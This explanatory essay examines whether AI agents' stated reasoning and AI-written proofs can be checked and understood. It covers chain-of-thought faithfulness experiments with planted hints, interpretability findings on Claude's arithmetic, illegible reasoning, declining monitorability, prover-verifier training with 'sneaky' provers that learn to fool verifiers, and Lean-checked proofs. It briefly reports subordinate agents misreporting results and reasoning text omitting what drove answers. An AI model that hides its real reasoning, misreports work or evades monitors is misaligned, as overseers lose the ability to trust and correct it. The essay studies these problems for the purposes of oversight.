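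A tree could show the second agent's simple analysis as ruled out for a respectable methodological reason. But the same objection applied to the first agent's analysis, and that agent accepted the result without question. Since the agents' instructions differed only in the stated belief, the belief is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, yet it appears in neither log entry. A reviewer checking the reason would find nothing wrong with it. AI reviewers found no major errors in 86% of the final analyses, and in a sample of 40, most of the human experts assessing each analysis agreed for 78% of them.

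The results of the dropped analyses can reveal more than the reasons for dropping them. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 logged analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, then calculated how unusual a reported result was among them. For a result in one tail of the distribution, their *m*-value is

*m* = 2 × (share of analyses at least as extreme in the same direction)

If 6 out of 400 acceptable analyses give a result at least as extreme, *m* = 2 × 6/400 = 0.03. One human analysis that found a strongly negative effect had this value. A low *m*-value doesn't prove that an analysis is wrong, since an unusual method can be the best one, and the value depends on which analyses the agents try. But a reader can tell from this one number that most other reasonable approaches would have given a less extreme result. The pool of analyses cost about $100 to produce.

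For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed the raw model calls and code behind two AI-written papers. They found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and given them up in favour of negative results. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more convincing. Subordinate agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The review shows that agents can report their research honestly, but two papers are too few to show how often they do.

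### Choices that the agent never mentioned

A tree built from an agent's commentary also can't include a choice that the agent didn't mention. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and written reports of 204 AI analyses of whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Only about 64% of the decisions in the code could be recovered from the reports. For 19 human teams who had analysed the same data, the figure was about 53%. Around 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the text.

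The limit of 20 samples could easily have been one of these silent decisions. Atlas's agent describes every turn, so its descriptions may include more than a final report would. But an agent that writes 20 into the code without treating it as a choice won't list 2,000 as a rejected option.

Reading the code would reveal the 20, but it wouldn't always show that there was a reasonable alternative. Balaji and colleagues find alternatives by comparing runs. If some analyses handle a problem differently from others, there was a choice, even if no agent mentioned it. They found 17 choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and that substantially divided them. The one most closely associated with the final verdict was how to estimate standard errors, a detail that a short account of a run could easily omit.

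Paul could benefit from this with three runs instead of 204. Each run in the immigration experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so he could afford two extra runs for a question of that size. Software could compare the code from the three runs and add a branch wherever they differed, such as "this run required exact wording, and the other two did not." It would miss any choice that all three runs made the same way, but it could find choices the agent didn't notice it was making.

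## Whether a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

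Schools teach addition this way, and every step is correct. But the researchers at Anthropic, who could inspect the model's internal calculations, found that it had used a different method. One part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without causing a mistake.

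### How the researchers could tell

A language model calculates with a huge set of numbers, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only on certain inputs, so a person can often work out what it stands for.
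2. They recorded how active the features were on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.
3. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to 95, and removed those that contributed little.
4. They changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the tracing predicted. This step matters because the replacement is an imperfect copy.

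In outline, the third step produced this picture:

```
about 36 + about 60      ->  sum is near 92  --+

+-->  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9    ->  sum ends in 5   --+
```

One test of the fourth kind asked the model to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too, although nothing in the text looked like a sum. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. A reader could not have predicted this change from the account about carrying the 1.

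The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation and found the same features active, so the model hadn't switched to the school method there. They think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but develops its own methods of adding through a separate process.

In Miller's terms, the account of carrying is a justification. It supports the answer 95 but may not help anyone predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries correctly can add numbers of any length, but a method that relies on a rough sense of the total might fail on long ones.

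Some stated reasons do pass this kind of test. In another example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain on the right side of the abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, even though the question didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Features for gallbladder problems had also been active the first time.

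Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The examples therefore show that a model's stated reason can be false or true, but not how often either happens.

### Planting a hint

The account of the addition came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. Many newer models write *reasoning text*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, and researchers have tested whether it does by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these experiments, how faithful the text is depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

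Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a simpler test that needs no access to the model's internal calculations. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, the answer was in data attached to the question, and in a third, the answer came with a message about unauthorised access to the system.

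If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers selected these cases and checked whether the reasoning text mentioned using the hint.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The switches to options that the hint did not favour show roughly how often this happens. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with four options each, 300 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the other two. Chance alone then accounts for about 20 switches to each option, and

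share of switches due to the hint = 1 − (40 / 2) / 300 = 0.93

If the reasoning text mentions the hint in 75 of the 300 cases, the raw rate is 25%. Dividing by 0.93 to correct for chance raises the rate to 27%, so chance would explain few of the cases where the text doesn't mention the hint.

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

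These rates depend heavily on the hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model comments on harmful hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning.

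### What a missing mention proves

When a hint changes many of a model's answers but the model's stated reasoning rarely mentions it, the reasoning is usually omitting something that decided those answers. A reader would be misled about what would have changed the result. A single changed answer is weaker evidence, because it might have changed by chance.

If a model's stated reasoning leaves out a hint, that doesn't prove the model intended to deceive anyone. The hint may have made one option more likely without becoming a reason the model could state. The rest of the stated reasoning may still be accurate. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer, for example to dismiss it.

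The bracket order shows how little a reader can conclude from silence. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent chose supplier B because B stood higher in the catalogue. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning text would mention this a quarter of the time if it were true, and never otherwise. If the text doesn't mention it, the chance becomes

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.16

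Reading the entire text and finding no mention of the catalogue would therefore lower the buyer's suspicion from 20% to 16%. If the text did mention the catalogue, the buyer would be nearly certain.

The buyer could learn more by repeating the experiment on a small scale. Moving supplier A to the top of the catalogue and running the agent again, without letting it place an order, would show whether the position mattered. Changing the assembly date to 20 March would show whether the deadline mattered. Each test would need several runs to rule out chance, but the agent would carry out most of the steps. The buyer would also have to suspect the catalogue order before testing it. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, researchers could identify the stated belief as the influence because they had planted it.

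Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and if this happens consistently, something other than the rivers' lengths is probably biasing the model toward yes. In the paper's tests, models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

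### Text that people cannot read

The reasoning text discussed so far reads well but leaves out something that mattered. Reasoning text can also include everything that mattered but be impossible to follow. Omissions are more likely to mislead, because readers notice unreadable text immediately but get no warning when something is missing.

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to check the reasoning text of 14 models for meaningless passages. Apart from the Claude models, the reasoning models often produced such passages, then returned to normal prose for the final answer. The problem was worse on harder questions, where an explanation would be most useful.

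It is unclear whether the unreadable passages help the model answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its text, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts had helped. However, removing parts of any argument may damage the rest. When the model answered the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. Some of the unreadable passages may be by-products of training that rewarded right answers regardless of readability.

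Researchers don't agree on what counts as readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several definitions from earlier work. Under one, a text is readable if a person can read and follow it, though the researchers who used this definition had an AI judge decide. Under another, a text is readable if a weaker model can use it to reject bad answers. In a third study, researchers asked people directly. These tests can give different results for the same text. A text can make sense from line to line but skip a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in, according to the paper. A judge looking for meaningless words would pass such a text, even though the reader couldn't check it.

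### Reading a summary instead

Many users never see a model's original reasoning text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid this text and showed users a summary written by a model. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the text for signs of misbehaviour, and thought this would work better if it didn't train the model to make the text presentable. By this argument, hiding the original helps keep it informative, although only the company benefits directly.

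Companies also want to stop others from training models on this reasoning text, a form of copying called distillation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as a cybersecurity issue too. A model that is good at hacking could pass on some of that skill to models trained on its reasoning.

A summary can put the steps in order, translate odd wording into plain language and reduce an hour's reading to a few seconds. But whatever writes it has to decide what the reader can do without. Suppose the purchasing agent's reasoning text contained this line:

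> Schedule last edited in February, may be out of date. Use 10 March anyway.

A summary of the model's reasoning might read, "Checked the project schedule and chose the supplier that could meet the deadline." This is true to the text but omits the model's doubt about the assembly date. The doubt did not affect the order, but it is what the buyer most needs to see, because the date had changed.

Each stage can also lose information that the previous one kept. If reasoning text mentions a decisive influence a quarter of the time, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the user will learn of the influence one time in eight. The figure of one half is invented, but any loss makes the absence of a mention less informative than in the hint experiment.

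A fluent summary of unreadable text hides from the user that the text made no sense, and it may supply a connection between steps that wasn't there. Keeping the original available, much as LEDGER keeps the original records behind its links, would help an auditor but not the user, who has only the summary.

### Reasoning without writing it down

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything first, the reasoning it does write may have little to do with its answer, even if the text is easy to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies how the stages of building a model affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Wang and colleagues used two indirect measures of monitorability: how capable the model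 is without reasoning text, and how far it can control what its reasoning text contains.

Capability without reasoning text improved with some changes to the model's architecture and with lower perplexity. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

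If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

The connection probably exists because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may give two numbers and then their sum, without showing the working. To predict the sum, the model has to calculate it internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59. Better prediction therefore tends to require more unwritten reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this, because the purpose of initial training is to lower perplexity.

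Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Greater control gives a reader less reason to assume that something missing from the text played no part in the model's reasoning, though it isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect and concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

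draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without reasoning text. The post asks every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models. It also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. This would let a model do more calculation before it writes each token.

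OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning text revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The post predicts that within a year the text will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) likewise found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

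### When the text has to do some of the work

Reasoning text still has value for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, acknowledges that monitoring this text will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does. It recommends using the text alongside those methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring reasoning text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning tends to reveal more.

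The best argument for relying on the stated reasoning is that a model may need to write it out to do a hard task. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each token. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but a long calculation may require it to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, so if a written result is wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too, and a reader who finds the mistake has found the real cause.

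A model can use a planted hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so the hint experiment tests reasoning text where the model needs it least. The low rates at which models mention these hints don't show that their reasoning text would be equally uninformative about a calculation spanning several pages.

But a model may need to write down one part of its reasoning and not another. Suppose the purchasing agent has to compare 300 suppliers on price, delivery and terms of sale. It may need to write out the comparison, but it can favour suppliers near the top of the catalogue without mentioning it. The figures would all be genuine, but the buyer still wouldn't know why the agent looked at some suppliers much more closely than others.

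Experiments also show that a model's reasoning text can be an unreliable account of its reasoning even when the model needs the text to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts tasks by how much a model depends on its reasoning text, then intervenes to test whether the text reveals how the model reached its answer. The researchers found failures at three levels of dependence, in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. As models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, they will also need the text for fewer tasks.

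Monitoring also demands less of the text than explanation does. A monitor looking for misconduct may need only one revealing sentence, while a buyer wants to know what the agent will do with the next order. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured both uses in three small models before and after training them to reason more briefly. After most of the training, the texts were less helpful for predicting the models' answers to related questions, but they still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. Where monitoring did get worse, the loss was larger when training had shortened the text more. A company could therefore shorten its purchasing agent's reasoning without weakening its monitor, yet leave the buyer less able to predict which supplier the agent will choose for the hinges.

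## Correct mathematics that people struggle to follow

A reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it misdescribed its own calculation, but the steps it wrote still prove that the sum is 95. Readers of mathematics therefore don't need a faithful account of how the result was found, but they still have to check that the text is correct and understand why the result is true, and AI has made checking much easier than understanding.

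### Training a model to write solutions people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. The models came from the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, but the researchers measured how training that rewards only right answers affects readers, which still matters.

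The first model received a reward whenever its final answer was correct. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became mostly unintelligible. Eventually they reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Paid reviewers then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

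To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* learns to check them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier studies solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover gets other problems, each with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky one for a wrong solution that does.
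3. The researchers add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the training material and train a fresh verifier.

The reward that worked best depends on whether the verifier scores a solution above or below the average for that problem. Above the average, the prover gains the difference if the solution suits its role and loses it if not. At or below the average, it gets −1 whatever the solution says. With invented scores, the rewards would be:

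| Solution | Verifier's score compared with average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Obviously wrong | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the third row, a correct solution that the small verifier can't follow earns as little reward as an obvious mistake. This pushes the helpful prover to write for a weaker reader. It probably also reduces accuracy somewhat, because it discourages methods that work but are hard to follow.

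Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the reviewers became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, the reviewers could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was much better at mathematics than that model. But it still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

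Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single mistake, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. Reviewers caught fewer sneaky solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. One model played both roles, so the same training taught it to write clearly and to mislead.

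The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became strong but its solutions were hard for people to judge, so a more capable verifier was not a better stand-in for a person with little time.

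All this concerns the effort needed to check a solution. A reviewer who correctly accepts a solution in 45 seconds may have followed each line without seeing why the method works. Kirchner and colleagues drew a similar distinction between verifying a solution and understanding how the model reasoned, and argued that correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and doesn't change during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its content. In the experiments, the rewritten solutions looked easier to follow and the system lost no accuracy. The researchers left proper tests with people for later, so it is too early to say that the tax is gone.

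They suggest another possible cause of the original tax. The 2024 prover had to write out its solution without reasoning first, so it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Today's reasoning models can work out the answer before they explain it, so the tax might be smaller for them.

### What Lean checks

By autumn 2026, people faced the same difficulty in mathematical research. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026) on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Fortnow noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, but that the results could amount to more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades.

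Some of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics so that software can check every step. Here is a two-line example:

```
theorem odd_sum : 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 5 * 5 :=
  by decide
```

The first line states the claim, and the second gives the proof. The word `decide` makes Lean prove the claim by calculation. Lean computes both sides, gets 25 each time, and builds a formal proof, which a small core program then checks against the rules of logic. If someone changed the 9 to an 8, Lean would reject the proof.

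Anyone who trusts Lean can now be sure that the first five odd numbers add up to five squared. But the two lines give no hint of why the total should be a square. A drawing does:

```
1 2 3 4 5
2 2 3 4 5
3 3 3 4 5
4 4 4 4 5
5 5 5 5 5
```

The drawing is a square made of numbers, with one 1, then three 2s around it, then five 3s, seven 4s and nine 5s. Each odd number adds another layer to the square, so adding 11 to the 25 numbers already there must give 36, the next square. Someone who has seen the drawing can predict that total and the one after it, while someone who has seen only the Lean proof would have to calculate each one.

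Lean can also prove the general rule, and a careful author can give a Lean proof a clear structure and helpful comments. But Lean accepts a clumsy proof as readily as an elegant one, and it can check a million tedious steps that no person would read. A model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts would have no more incentive to write clearly than the model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for right answers.

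A Lean proof is a complete record, like the log of the bracket order. Unlike that log, it also guarantees that the work is right, provided the first line means what its author intended. Lean can't check this, so a person still has to read the statement closely. In the example this takes seconds, but the statement of a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them could turn a famous problem into an easy one. Even so, reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof.

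Reading a whole Lean proof would often be a poor way to learn the idea behind it. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a classic result whose proof comes down to one formula and a short argument about probability. Claude could translate the argument into Lean without much trouble. But the Lean proof must also show that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly, a point so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when explaining the result a year earlier. That part was very complicated to write in Lean, so it would take up the most space in such a file while teaching the reader the least.

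People can also check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that when he started graduate school in 1985, his adviser Michael Sipser gave him a handwritten proof of an important lemma by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked everything. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow "had nothing." He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

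### A hypothesis that fell in October

On 26 October, three weeks after its first release, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions on them. Each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions.

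Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for 50 variables is about a quadrillion. Cleverer methods need fewer, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a limit to the savings. Their hypothesis was that some constant *c* above zero exists such that

time needed by any algorithm ≥ 2^(*c* × *n*)

If *c* were 0.4, for example, ten more variables would multiply this minimum by 2⁴ = 16, however large the puzzle already was.

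Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm. Leaving out a less important factor, and writing *C* for a constant, it is

time ≤ 2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* replaces the fixed number in the hypothesis, and it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The algorithm therefore eventually beats any proposed value of *c*, so the hypothesis is false.

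The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 4/4 = 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and falls to 8/16 = 0.5 only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that even the faster of the paper's two versions of the algorithm saves no time on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions), because it simply tries all the possibilities. No computer could store a larger puzzle than that, so nobody will ever benefit from running the algorithm, and its only value is in what people can learn from it.

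Szeider also read OpenAI's formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, which Lean can't check. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. A Claude model discovered the algorithm, and this paper too has a Lean proof, which software has checked. On Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, a label beside the title reads "Human understanding: some parts", meaning that people had so far understood only some of the argument.

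### How simpler proofs helped

By Wednesday 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They didn't try to match the speed of OpenAI's algorithm, because refuting ETH only requires the exponent to grow more slowly than *n*, no matter how much more slowly. Settling for a weaker bound made the argument easier to follow, and no computer could have used the speed they gave up, so the trade was well worth making.

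Fortnow advised anyone who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's paper. He hadn't verified OpenAI's proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was finished. O'Donnell's paper also mentions a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux spotted, about how quickly an ordinary computer can imitate a theoretical machine that always guesses right.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reproduces their note on how they used AI. They write that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches and for turning sketches into formal proofs, and that it also helped with the writing. At about the same time, Siggy (2026), who has a doctorate in physics, not computer science, gave a rough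 outline in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a post on a blog about mathematics, philosophy and other subjects.

Nobody tested readers on the original and the simpler versions, so we don't know how much more people understood. The evidence is indirect: an expert recommended one version over another, two researchers built an argument from their own ideas, and someone outside the field felt able to explain the result to others. This happened quickly compared with Håstad's lemma, which took Fortnow years.

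It also resembles the translator experiment, in that one system found the solution and others put it into a form that readers could follow. But O'Donnell and Kintali were free to change OpenAI's argument, because a proof can be checked on its own. A person who rewrites an agent's reasons for choosing supplier B doesn't have this freedom, since a better argument for B may not be the agent's argument.

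The refutation of ETH was a famous result, and some of the best people in the field dropped other work to study it. Most of the 722 manuscripts won't get that much attention. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to understand them all. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, was still working through the earlier results when he heard about the refutation from students.

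### Asking people to do the explaining

OpenAI had begun to treat this as a separate problem. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its announcement of 26 October, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still has to become scientific understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study the new results and advise on how to release them. For ETH, according to Fortnow, it will work with Ryan Williams and with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis and will now help to explain why it was wrong.

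A proof that Lean has checked is like "raw data" in that someone still has to work out which of its steps matter. But the phrase is misleading because raw data may contain errors that analysis has to remove, and the proof is already correct. OpenAI at least recognises that explaining these proofs takes organised work, but academics will do most of it, and a handful of expert groups can't do it for hundreds of results.

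STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has put the duty on authors instead. Every submission to its 2027 edition must include a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers require this because AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone cares, and they don't want talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose how.

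STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible speaker who isn't AI-generated, though AI may help with the slides and the structure of the talk. The video should cover the ideas and intuition behind the proofs, the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. It can't supply a proof that is missing from the paper, and it stays private. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

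Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and bicycles suggests that this is a more demanding test than asking authors whether they understand their paper. Sipser's question to Fortnow worked the same way.

But a recording doesn't show whether an author can answer questions, which is what worries the organisers. An author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and a good performer might be more convincing than a nervous speaker who knows the subject well. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would also be hard to arrange at this scale, because STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos alone would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if only one of them watches each video.

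The organisers call the new policies experiments. Authors will hear on 1 February 2027 whether STOC has accepted their papers, so nobody can yet say whether the videos help to identify papers that their authors don't understand. The videos also test only the authors' understanding, not whether the audience in Atlanta will understand the talks next June.

### Using a result without understanding it

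The case for putting understanding first is older than AI-written proofs. William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand and think about it, and that theorems and proofs serve that purpose. One of his examples was the theorem that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result.

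Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a dense style that assumed readers already knew a great deal. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject or advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was leaving little for anyone else to prove. He concluded that they had wanted understanding more than a list of solved problems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many other mathematicians joined him.

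Thurston's experience is a warning about releasing hundreds of AI-written papers at once, although the comparison isn't exact. He could explain his ideas to anyone who asked, while an author who understands only parts of an AI's proof would need help with the rest, which an AI system can be asked to explain. Fortnow suggests using AI this way to get past a difficult step. He has found Claude better at writing up mathematics than the OpenAI model behind the October papers.

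Mathematicians have always relied on results they don't fully understand. Fortnow admits he gave up on the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only small parts of them, even after hearing its authors speak about it. He trusted them and others who had presumably read the paper. Trusting proof-checking software such as Lean is an improvement on that. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), he expected such software to let referees spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a theorem is worth publishing. Discussing learning algorithms, he also asked whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record.

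People can draw new conclusions from the refutation of ETH without understanding its proof. The Clique problem, for example, asks whether a network of *n* people contains a group of a given size who all know one another. ETH implied that this takes exponential time. A reduction to 3-SAT gives each person a variable that is true if they are in the group, and adds a condition for each pair of strangers that stops both from being in it. Counting the members takes extra variables, but their number grows only in proportion to *n*, so the new algorithm can solve Clique in less than exponential time too. This argument uses only the statement of the theorem, so anyone can rely on the theorem once its proof has been checked.

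The statement also shows some of the result's limits. Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Someone who knows the running time and the size of the translation can work this out without reading the proof.

Other questions can't be answered from the statement of the result alone. A stronger version of ETH, which fell with it, implied that there is no fast way to search *n* lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a one in the same place. Comparing nearly all the pairs was thought to be close to the best possible method. The refutation removes the reason for believing this, but it doesn't provide a faster method, and as Fortnow notes, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. To make progress,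 researchers would have to find the idea that makes the 3-SAT algorithm work and see whether it also works for lists. Anyone who wants to improve the algorithm, or to judge whether it can be improved, would also have to find that idea.

A checked result is enough for someone who will use the theorem exactly as stated, once someone competent has confirmed that the statement means what it seems to. Anyone who wants to change, extend or teach the theorem has to understand the proof. The Lean file doesn't mark which lines contain the decisive idea, and they are mixed in with steps showing that a computer can do simple arithmetic quickly.
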